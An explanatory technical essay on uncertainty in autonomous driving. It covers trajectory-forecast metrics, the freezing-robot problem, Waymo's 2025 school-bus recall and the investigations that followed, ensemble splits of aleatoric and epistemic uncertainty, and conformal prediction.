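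A planner that received only the average path would make two kinds of mistake. Suppose the car is 1.9 metres wide and drives in the centre of the lane, taking up the space from 0.8 to 2.7 metres from the kerb. After one second, a crossing pedestrian is 1.4 metres from the kerb, in the car's path, but the average position is only 0.7 metres out, so the planner treats the way as clear. After 2.5 seconds, the average position is in front of the car, so the planner brakes, although neither path puts the pedestrian there. A planner that received both paths would have a 50% chance of a person being in front of the car after one second, which is reason enough to slow down.

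A common way of training networks produces this error. If engineers penalise the square of the distance between a single forecast and the true position, forecasting "kerb" gives a penalty of 0 half the time and 12.25 the other half, an average of about 6.1. Forecasting "far side" gives the same average. Forecasting the middle of the lane gives a penalty of 1.75², or about 3.1, every time. The network therefore learns to forecast the middle, even though that is never right.

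### Scoring only the best guess

Several paths are harder to score than one. The most common measure, minADE (minimum average displacement error), uses only the path that turned out to be closest:

$$\text{minADE} = \min_k \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert y_t^k - \hat{y}_t \rVert$$

where $y_t^k$ is the position on path $k$ at time $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ is the person's true position. A related measure, minFDE, compares only the final positions. Baniodeh and colleagues also use a weighted error, wADE, which multiplies each path's average error by its probability and adds up the results.

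Suppose the pedestrian crosses. The table applies both ideas to her final position for three forecasts.

| Forecast | Error of the best path | Error weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cross 50%, wait 50% | 0 m | 1.75 m |
| Cross 1%, wait 99% | 0 m | 3.47 m |
| Average path only | 1.75 m | 1.75 m |

The best-path measure gives a perfect score to a forecast that rated crossing at 1%, although a planner might well have ignored that path and driven on. The score is too generous because the best path is picked once the pedestrian's actual path is known, and the planner has to act before then. Extra guesses can also raise the score but never lower it, so a model can do well by spreading its paths widely. The weighted measure gives the 1% forecast a poor score, but it rates the impossible average path as highly as the sensible pair, so neither measure is enough alone.

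Two further measures are based on whether the forecast covered the true outcome. The miss rate is the share of road users for whom none of the forecast paths, usually six, came within a set distance of the true position. The distance allowed grows with speed and with how far ahead the forecast looks. Mean average precision takes the forecast probabilities into account and sorts the true paths into eight groups, such as straight, left turn, U-turn and stationary. Each group counts equally, so a model cannot get a high score from straight driving alone. These groups suit vehicles better than people, because a child who dashes between two cars is put in the "straight" group with everyone who walks calmly across at a green light.

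### What more data and computing power achieved

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 networks of different sizes on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, and measured how the forecasts improved with computing power. The training loss, which is lower when the network gives higher probability to what people did next, fell along a predictable curve:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used in training, $b$ is negative, and $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of computing would get below. The distance errors fell too.

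A curve with a floor fitted the results better than one without, but the cause of the floor is unclear. It may be that people are unpredictable, which would make the floor aleatoric. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that it could also come from too little data or from the limited description of the scene that the network receives. If the limited description is the cause, adding a pedestrian's posture might lower a floor that appears to come from human unpredictability.

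For the same amount of computing, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. The researchers suspect this is because driving models need more data to learn less common behaviour. Their study plots separate losses for pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, but each loss is an average over everything that group does, including easily predicted behaviour such as walking along a pavement. For rare manoeuvres, it reports the average over the eight groups of paths. These results don't show how well the networks would predict what a child near a school would do.

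Generating more futures also improved the scores, with diminishing returns for each network. The number of futures should matter most for rare behaviour. If the network gives a pedestrian a 1% chance of stepping out, there is a 53% chance that none of 64 runs will show it. With 1,024 runs, at least one almost certainly will, although the software may still discard that future when it reduces the results to six paths.

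Larger networks also drove better in simulation, which is a stronger result than a better forecast. A drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Failures fell as computing power rose, but the combined count does not show how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions. The 2026 tests on uncommon real scenes, described earlier, suggest that rare situations are still difficult.

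### When the forecast changes what people do

A pedestrian at the kerb is also forecasting what the car will do, and she is more likely to cross if it slows. Suppose she crosses 90% of the time when the car slows and 10% of the time when it keeps its speed, and that drivers in the training recordings slowed half the time. A network that ignores the car's plan would learn that she crosses 50% of the time, which is wrong for both plans. The car might then brake because of that forecast, which would make her more likely to cross.

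A car that forecasts "wait" and drives on may also frighten her into waiting. The forecast would then be recorded as correct, although she might have crossed if the car had slowed. Engineers cannot simply work out the effect of slowing from recordings, because human drivers often slow after noticing that somebody is about to step out.

This makes testing difficult. In a replay of a recorded drive, the pedestrian repeats what she did on the original drive, even if the simulated car behaves differently. Baniodeh and colleagues mixed replayed road users with simulated ones that could react. These had learned from recordings of people responding mostly to human drivers, and people may treat a driverless car differently.

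Cooke, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncertainty*, argue that self-driving cars should model how their own actions affect people's uncertainty and behaviour, and should make their intentions clear. Slowing early helps make a car's intentions clear without a special signal, because it gives a pedestrian time to work out that the car will let her pass. The paper proposes a research agenda and does not test whether such a car would be safer.

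### The freezing robot

A robot whose planner allows for everything people might do can become unable to move. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres.

Suppose three people walk towards a robot along a corridor 6 metres wide, at 1, 3 and 5 metres from one wall. Each is half a metre wide, and the uncertainty in each person's predicted sideways position grows by half a metre in both directions every second. After one second, each person might be anywhere in a strip 1.5 metres wide, which leaves gaps between the strips. After two seconds, the strips are 2.5 metres wide and together cover the whole corridor, so no path is certain to be free. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*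 (2018) calls this the "uncertainty explosion".

Trautman and Krause concluded that the freezing had little to do with the forecasts of each person's path or the uncertainty in them. Even a robot that knew exactly where everyone would walk if it were not there could freeze in a dense crowd, because those paths might leave no gap wide enough for it. People get through such crowds because others move aside for them. The robot freezes because it treats people as obstacles that will not respond to it.

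Their alternative is to forecast the robot and the people together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, developed a method called interacting Gaussian processes, in which each person's future is a probability distribution over smooth paths. In simplified form, it is

$$p(\text{all paths}) \propto \psi(\text{all paths}) \prod_i p_i(\text{path}_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast for person or robot $i$ alone. The factor $\psi$ is close to 1 when everyone keeps apart and close to 0 when any two paths nearly collide. In the corridor, this makes futures in which the robot advances and two people each step aside more probable than futures in which they collide. The robot follows its own part of a likely joint future. Trautman and colleagues carried out 488 runs in dense human crowds and concluded that a model of cooperation is critical to safe and efficient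 movement.

Waymo's step-by-step forecasts of eight road users also rely on joint prediction, but the cooperation is learned from recordings instead of written into a formula. Joint prediction avoids the mistake of assuming that nobody will make room, but it works only if people do move aside. *Frozone* (2020) aimed to reduce freezing in moderately dense crowds without assuming that people would move. *L2B* (2020) gave the robot a way to ask people to clear a path, but noted that getting through very congested places was still hard.

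Assuming that people will give way is riskier for a car than for a small robot at walking pace. If 99 in 100 pedestrians give way and the car cannot stop for the other one, it will hit somebody about once in every 100 encounters. A car can safely test whether people will cooperate only at a speed that lets it stop if they don't. At 3 mph, with a half-second delay before braking, it stops in about 0.8 metres, so it can edge through a crowd outside a stadium. At 17 mph it needs about 8 metres, and a girl running out from behind an SUV has no time to give way.

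## Stopped school buses: when a driverless car misreads what others intend

A school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm is much easier to predict than a pedestrian at a kerb, who may cross or wait. The bus is picking up or dropping off children and will stay put until they are clear. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped until the bus moves again. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past such buses, sometimes after stopping for them.

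### An obstruction that did not exist

Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. For example, a car should move if it is blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), while a car was yielding to a stopped school bus, the software sometimes judged that the car might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way, although the school bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

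The car was already yielding, so the software had recognised the bus and chosen the right response. It then wrongly inferred that another vehicle needed the car to move, and ranked "do not obstruct" above "stay stopped". Better measurements from the car's cameras, lidar and radar would not have corrected this error.

Correcting either mistake would have prevented the violation. If the forecast had been correct, the car would have had no obstruction to clear. Waymo describes its remedy as a change to the ranking and does not mention correcting the forecast. Fixing the ranking is the better choice because the car then stays stopped even when the software misjudges what the bus is about to do.

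The two rules can conflict, for instance when a fire engine comes up behind a car that is waiting for a school bus. The car could pull over without passing the bus, but if there is no room, the fire engine may have to wait, because a child could be crossing out of the sensors' view. The bus itself gives the car no reason to move before its driver has closed the door and turned off the signals, because, as Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the bus will not leave until then.

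### How a new forecast can break an old rule

Waymo's cars had followed the rule about priority vehicles for some time without this problem. It appeared with the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Engineers call this a regression because an update broke something that used to work.

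Waymo has not published the forecasts, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a car moves aside whenever its software estimates a more than 50% chance that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. If a new forecasting method raises that estimate beside a stopped school bus from 10% to 60%, the car will drive off where it used to wait, even though the rule and its threshold haven't changed. The rule was safe in that situation only because the old forecasts never triggered it.

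The new method could even be more accurate overall. Suppose it cuts wrong forecasts from 5% to 4% across all other scenes, but raises them from 1% to 50% for school buses with active signals, which appear in one scene in 10,000. That adds about 0.005 percentage points to the overall error rate, which nobody would notice beside a one-point improvement. Engineers would need to score school buses separately to see the fault. Even a school bus test could miss it if the test ended once the car had stopped, because the error came when the car set off again.

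In *Written Testimony* to the US Senate, Waymo's chief safety officer, Peña (2026), said that the company issues no software update without a three-stage review that draws on 12 methods of assessing safety. If so, the August release passed that review. Koopman argues that Waymo drove most of its 100 million-plus miles on earlier software, so they are little guide to how the current version will behave. The regression supports his argument when applied to a specific skill. It is weaker evidence against Waymo's overall crash record, which remained good with the months after the August release included.

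### Violations during and after the update

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall of 3,067 cars on 10 December. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations, from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions.

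Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses and counted more violations. Its letter to Waymo of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), reported 19 since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo had written on 5 November that software updates were in place, and the district concluded that the updates were not working. But NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* dates the latest of the 19 to 14 November. That was three days before Waymo finished installing the correction, so the cars in those five cases may still have had the old software.

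That explanation does not account for the later violations. On 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, and the NTSB mentions another on 14 January.

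That makes six in about eight weeks. If holidays closed the schools for three of those weeks, the rate fell only from 1.5 to about 1.1 per school week. A fleet that had not improved would still have six or fewer in that time about three times in ten, so these numbers are too small to show whether the update helped.

The district had asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused because it believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Koopman argues that Waymo should have put stopped school buses outside its operational design domain, either by avoiding bus routes at those hours or by treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading. Such a restriction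 would have been easier to enforce than Waymo's later one on flooded roads, because school districts know in advance where and when their buses stop.

### Other reasons for passing a bus

The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026, and its preliminary account of the 12 January violation describes a different failure. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus that was picking up students. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth driver passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the driver behind it followed.

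In this case the software had not classed the car as being in the way. It could not interpret the signals with confidence, so the car stayed where it was and asked for help. That was sensible, but one wrong answer from a person could send it past a loading bus, when waiting would have caused only a short delay. Nobody outside the company knows how many other violations began this way. Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all of them refused to say, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

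The incident in Atlanta, Georgia, that prompted NHTSA's investigation may have had another cause. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that approached the right side of a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down its left side. Waymo told the Austin television station KXAN that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible. A bus's stop arm is on its left, so this might explain why the car set off, but not why it kept going once it reached that side.

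Koopman objects that the recall does not explain many of the Austin videos, in which the cars never visibly slowed. KXAN's review, which NewsNation published, found that some cars did not stop. Others stopped briefly and drove on seconds later, and only these clearly match the recalled fault. A third group passed the first of the bus's two stop arms, halted abruptly beside the bus and then passed the second. The abrupt halt looks more like late recognition of the signals.

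Waymo's actions also suggest that recognition was part of the problem. It linked only 12 citations to the recalled fault, although Austin alone had recorded 20 violations by the time of the recall. In early December it spent four hours testing two cars with seven buses from different manufacturers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In a statement to Fox 7 Austin, the company mentioned collecting data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions". If its training data contained few examples of some types of bus lights, the cars' uncertainty about them would be epistemic, and reordering the rules would not remove it.

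### What "most incidents came after the fix" means

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 cars and replaces its preliminary evaluation. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reported that the agency found "a majority of incidents" happened after the date of the remedy. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It aims to complete recall queries within eight months, which in this case means by July 2027. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that the NTSB has added an incident from 25 March 2026 to its investigation. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

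The fix may have worked even though most of the incidents came after it, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks and the period since then is much longer. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 25 in the 35 or so school weeks that followed, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about two-thirds. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual change because NHTSA marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

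Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, The Straits Times reported. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between then and November. If Waymo's statement is correct and the district kept issuing tickets as before, Waymo's cars have improved greatly. But the citations stopped four months after Waymo finished installing the recall remedy, so later changes probably account for much of the improvement.

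### Are Waymo's cars better than human drivers at this?

Waymo has defended its cars by pointing out that they have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That does not answer the district's complaint, since a car can pass many school buses illegally before it hits a child. The company also said its cars proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path, but the district's letter describes one that passed a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

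Waymo's claim that it does better than people around school buses is more relevant, and human drivers set a low standard. School Bus Fleet cites a 2025 survey that estimated about 39.3 million illegal passes a year in the United States. By January 2026, Austin's school district had issued more than 7,000 violations to all drivers and 24 to Waymo.

Travis Pickford, an assistant chief in the district's police department, acknowledged that 24 looked like a small share, but said that about 98% of people who received one violation in the first semester did not receive a second. This is weaker evidence than it seems that drivers learn from a fine. If violations were spread at random and 1% of the city's cars received one, more than 99% of the drivers caught would avoid a second that semester even if they had learned nothing from the fine. The district's argument is stronger for Waymo alone, because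 one software correction should change every car in the fleet, yet the violations continued after the company had announced one.

Koopman roughly compares violations per car. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so its 24 violations amount to 12 per 100 cars, against about one per 100 for human drivers. But robotaxis drive much further. NHTSA's 2025 figures of about 2,000 cars and two million miles a week imply 1,000 miles per car each week, while a private car driven 12,000 miles a year averages about 230. Adjusting for distance reduces the ratio from 12 to one to a little under three to one. This still counts against Waymo's claim for that period, but only as loose evidence, because the mileage includes driving at times when school buses aren't running.

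The right measure is the number of illegal passes per encounter with a bus whose signals are active. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how many times each Waymo car had encountered a stopped school bus. For every incident, it also asked for the software version, the time of any request for remote help and an explanation of the car's decision. The answers would show whether the rate fell after the November update and which causes remained.

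Waymo could quickly produce a useful estimate of how often its cars commit violations around school buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a statement from Peña that the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If they went through 3,000 encounters without a violation, the true rate would, with 95% confidence, be below about one in 1,000. Waymo's safety board also reviewed an estimate for human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the company has published neither rate.

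The cameras on the buses provide an independent check on the cars' own records, which could be incomplete because a car that failed to recognise a bus's signals might not log the encounter. If the district counted the vehicles that stopped as well as those that passed, it could use the same footage to calculate how often Waymo cars and human drivers pass stopped buses at the same stops.

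## Can a system tell which kind of uncertainty it faces?

When the Waymo car in Austin asked a remote assistant about a school bus's signals in January 2026, its uncertainty may have come from lights that were hard to see, or from lights that were clearly visible but unlike those in the training images. A closer view would help with the first problem and more training examples with the second. A single network's confidence score can't be used to tell them apart, because either problem can produce a score of 50%.

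### How an ensemble splits uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately, usually on the same examples but from different random starting values. Every network then analyses the same image. If the image is ambiguous, each network should give an answer with low confidence. If the image is unlike the training examples, the networks' answers may differ because training did not constrain them to match on such images.

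The usual measure of doubt is entropy. For a network that gives label $i$ a probability of $p_i$, it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The result is in bits. Complete certainty has an entropy of zero, and a choice between two equally likely labels has an entropy of one bit. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, set out the standard way to split it. With $N$ networks, whose predictions $p_1$ to $p_N$ have the average $\bar{p}$,

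$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n)}_{\text{average individual doubt}} + \text{disagreement}$$

The average uncertainty of the individual predictions estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting this average from the total uncertainty gives the disagreement between predictions, which estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two networks have to decide whether a figure at the roadside is a pedestrian or a signpost. The table gives four possible results, in bits.

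| Network 1 | Network 2 | Total | Individual doubt | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% pedestrian | 50% pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Certain it is a pedestrian | Certain it is a signpost | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Certain it is a signpost | Certain it is a signpost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% pedestrian | 50% pedestrian | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

The average prediction is 50% pedestrian in both of the first two rows, so only the split shows that the causes differ. If the figure in the third row is really a pedestrian, both networks are wrong and both measures are zero, so the car gets no warning. The networks can easily make the same mistake because they share their training data. For example, if none of the images showed people wearing reflective strips, every network in the ensemble has the same gap in its training.

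*Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) applies a similar split to forecasts of pedestrians' positions, using variance instead of entropy. The aleatoric part is the average of the networks' variances, and the epistemic part is the variance between their central forecasts. Suppose one network predicts that a pedestrian will be 1 metre from the kerb in two seconds and another predicts 3 metres, each with a standard deviation of half a metre. The aleatoric part is 0.25 square metres and the epistemic part is 1 square metre, so most of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks. The method then merges the forecasts into one bell curve centred on 2 metres, where neither network predicts the pedestrian will be. A planner that used only the centre of that curve would repeat the averaging mistake described earlier.

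### Do noise, unfamiliar scenes and people fit the split?

Driving researchers usually class sensor noise as aleatoric, as *UECP* (2026) does, but adding a second sensor or waiting can reduce the uncertainty it causes. In the earlier fog example, a dark coat kept 5% of its contrast at 100 metres and 22% at 50. A car at 30 mph covers the 50 metres between in under four seconds, so uncertainty that no network could remove from the first frame may be gone by the hundredth.

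Unfamiliar scenes fit the epistemic class better, although more data will not always help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves this with a constructed, noise-free case in which one bit of uncertainty remains after any amount of ordinary training data, but a single observation of a different kind removes it. Under the formula, that bit is epistemic because it consists entirely of disagreement between explanations that fit the data. It is not epistemic under the other common definition, which covers only uncertainty that shrinks with more training data, so the two definitions cannot both hold.

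Human behaviour is the hardest source of failure to assign to one kind of uncertainty. Fraunhofer classes it as chance, and *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) also treats the future behaviour of vehicles as intrinsically random. But how random behaviour looks depends on what information the network receives. Suppose half the pedestrians at a certain kerb step out. A network that represents each pedestrian as a moving box has one bit of uncertainty about whether the next one will step out. If gaze direction divided the pedestrians into a group that steps out 90% of the time and a group that does so 10% of the time, a network that received it would have only 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

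### The dispute over the two terms

Some researchers reject the dichotomy, and the second row of the table shows one reason. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* considers a system for which only two models still fit the data, and they predict opposite answers with complete certainty. Three definitions of epistemic uncertainty have serious defenders, and they give different results here. If it means disagreement between the models, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of models that remain plausible, it is close to zero, because training has ruled out all but two. If it depends on how much training data lies near the input, the example does not determine its value.

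Estimates of aleatoric uncertainty have a similar problem. Suppose that every network in an ensemble first shrinks the camera image, and that a distant pedestrian and a signpost then look identical. All the networks assign each possibility a probability of 50%, and the formula counts the whole bit of uncertainty as aleatoric, although a network that used the full image could tell them apart. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that when networks share a systematic error, current methods overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. A car company could therefore buy a new sensor when a better network would have been enough.

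*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also criticises the formula itself. The average uncertainty of individual networks trained on limited data is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after training on unlimited data, and it can be highly inaccurate.

The argument for keeping the distinction is that it helps engineers choose which data to label. Suppose a company has 10,000 frames on which its networks were uncertain, and can afford to label 1,000. Labelling a frame on which the networks contradict one another shows which of them is wrong, whereas labels will probably improve them little on frames where they are all uncertain in the same way. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* accepts that the distinction is useful for choosing new data in this way, and the post on ICLR Blogposts would keep the terms as long as researchers say exactly what they mean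 by them. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls the distinction a modelling convention that depends on the type of model and the inputs it receives. That seems right, and it makes the terms usable for a car once engineers have specified its sensors and software.

### Do the two estimates separate in practice?

The split is useful only if the two numbers behave differently. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. It used twelve methods, including ensembles, that produce a range of predictions for each image, and split the uncertainty with the entropy formula. It then ranked the images by each number and compared the rankings, where a rank correlation of 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, so an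 alarm based on disagreement would go off for many of the same images as one based on individual doubt.

Some correlation is natural, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45. When they abandoned the formula and paired two unrelated measures, the correlation was only 0.15. These measures were the uncertainty of an ordinary network's predictions and the distance of an image's features from those of the training images. The distance measure was also the best at detecting unfamiliar images, but the team had trained it for this task on the same kind and strength of image corruption as the test used. Its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one step stronger.

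Results on medical images are somewhat better. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 combinations of methods on lung scans, head and neck scans and photographs of the eye. Four or five specialists had outlined the relevant area in each image, and their disagreement served as a measure of real ambiguity. In most comparisons, as theory predicts, individual doubt matched the specialists' disagreement more closely, and disagreement between networks was better at flagging unfamiliar images. Ensembles of five networks separated the two kinds of uncertainty best, probably because each network had trained independently, while the methods that need less computation get their variety from a single training run.

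Even so, for every method that produced both estimates, the epistemic one was on average less than a fifth of the aleatoric one. The same team's work on structural limits found a related problem in ensembles trained on small photographs and handwritten digits. As the networks grew from 4 million to 41 million parameters, disagreement between them shrank to about 20% of total uncertainty, and the uncertainty of individual networks often detected unfamiliar images better than disagreement did.

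Part of the cause is arithmetical. Suppose one network gives "signpost" a probability of 100% and another gives it 99%. All the uncertainty comes from that 1% difference, yet the formula attributes 0.040 bits to the networks' individual uncertainty and only 0.005 bits to their disagreement. When all the networks are very confident of the same answer, disagreement cannot be the larger part. Large modern networks usually are very confident, so the epistemic estimate may be weakest in the networks carmakers would most like to use. Adding networks to the ensemble reduces this effect, but a car would have to run all of them on every frame.

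In these tests, a method can score well at detecting unfamiliarity when it has detected only poor image quality, a weakness that matters for driving. Mucsányi's team created "unfamiliar" images by corrupting ordinary photographs, and the medical study added blur and noise to two of its three collections. Blur is a standard cause of aleatoric uncertainty, so a strong reaction to it doesn't necessarily show that a method has detected unfamiliarity. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that the best method even depends on which of the usual tests is used.

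Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoided the problem by generating data for which they could calculate the true uncertainty of each kind. They compared 17 methods on 13 numerical datasets, none of which contained images. Most methods measured the spread of plausible answers but missed the error of a predictor that was consistently wrong, which is the case in the third row of the table.

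Evidence from street scenes is more limited. An earlier benchmark, ValUES, used Cityscapes and images from a video game, and simulated ambiguity by randomly swapping labels. According to the medical study, a simple rule added to a network could reproduce that kind of ambiguity perfectly, so success on it proves little. A better test needs images that several people have labelled independently, and these are scarce.

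Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, come closest to a driving task. On MOT17, a collection of videos for testing software that tracks people, they reported a correlation of only 0.048 between their aleatoric and epistemic scores over 21,324 detections. But they had chosen the weights in the epistemic score partly to reduce that correlation. Their aleatoric score is also a distance from typical image features, and Mucsányi's team found that this kind of measure was a good sign of epistemic uncertainty and unrelated to ambiguity. The aleatoric score may therefore be mislabelled, even if the two scores are independent.

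Training each estimate on its own target may work better. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a network to predict reducible errors and another to predict how much human labellers disagree. This substantially lowered the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse. But the method needs labels from several people, which few driving datasets have.

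### Telling a driving agent what it cannot see

Better uncertainty estimates make a car safer only if its driving changes in response. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the CARLA simulator. The driving agent had to cover 150 metres of straight road as fast as possible behind two cars that kept braking. It could accelerate or brake but not steer. It saw the road as a coarse map from above, from which the researchers sometimes deleted other cars.

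Three agents learned to drive by trial and error, over two million time steps each. The first always had a correct map. The second had a map from which cars were sometimes missing, with no signal to indicate when. The third had the same faulty map and a signal that identified which of four faults was present, such as "the nearest car ahead is missing" or "only the car behind is missing". All three then drove 60 test runs under each of several conditions.

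The first agent hit the car in front every time that car was missing from its map. The second learned to drive defensively everywhere, keeping a longer distance and driving more slowly. Even with a correct map, it finished only about 70% of its runs. The third braked less than the second under every condition and generally stayed closer to the car ahead. In one run it narrowed the gap when the signal changed to "correct", widened it slowly when cars ahead went missing from the map, and narrowed it to between 10 and 15 metres when only the car behind was missing.

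The signal therefore let the agent be cautious only when necessary, but the experiment does not show that it made driving safer. When faults changed at random, the third agent finished a third of its runs and travelled a slightly shorter distance on average than the second. These results do not suggest that it crashed less often. It was also slow to react when the fault changed.

The signal was also far better than any real uncertainty estimate, because it was never wrong and it described the error itself. An agent that receives "the nearest car ahead is missing" is in effect told that there is a car ahead. A real ensemble could at best indicate that its output might be wrong, and it would not do even that if every network had missed the car.

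### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction does not try to explain uncertainty. It replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. For a chosen error rate $\alpha$,

$$P(\text{the set contains the true answer}) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

Suppose engineers want a hit rate of 90%. They take 99 labelled images that the network did not train on and score each one by subtracting the network's confidence in the correct label from 1. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If that score is 0.8, the software's set for a new object will include every label with a confidence of at least 0.2, or 20%. If the network rates the object as 55% pedestrian, 35% cyclist and 10% car, the set is "pedestrian or cyclist", and the planner can allow for both.

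The guarantee holds because a new image is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so nine times in ten its score is no higher than the 90th. It holds even if the network is inaccurate or badly calibrated, although the sets may then become too large to be useful.

The guarantee depends on the new image being equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, and *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that real changes in conditions violate it. If the 99 images came from clear days and the car is now in fog, the correct label will often have a lower confidence. If that confidence falls below the 0.2 cutoff in 40% of foggy images, the hit rate in fog is 60%, and the output doesn't show the drop. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, make the same point about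 self-driving cars among pedestrians, whose behaviour can change with traffic, visibility and local custom.

It is hard to predict how badly the guarantee will fail. The work on diagnosing failures examined eight supply-chain tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that the hit rate fell by less than 1% in some and by more than 70% in others. Standard tests detected the change in all eight, but their results were almost no help in predicting which tasks would fail badly. In the worst cases, the predictions became more confident as they became wrong.

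The guarantee is an average, so it can also hold while the system fails on a rare kind of image, even when conditions have not changed since calibration. If 1% of both the calibration images and the new ones show fog, a system could leave the true label out of its prediction set for every foggy image and still reach 90% coverage overall, provided it achieved 91% on the rest. Calibrating separately for fog would solve this, but the car would then have to recognise fog. The guarantee also applies only to labels, so it does not cover a pedestrian whom the detector missed.

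Rahaman and Deshmukh try to preserve the guarantee by using a generative model to produce examples of changed conditions and adding a margin for the difference between those examples and reality. Their planner stayed safe under several kinds of change in a simulator. On a road, the margin would have to cover changes that nobody has yet measured.

### Slowing down, handing over, asking for help or stopping

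Slowing down is the most useful response when the image is poor or a person might do one of several things. It shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors more frames before the car reaches the hazard. Suppose fog cuts the distance at which a classifier becomes reliable from 30 metres to 15. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the highest speed from which the car can stop within that distance falls from about 38 mph to about 25.

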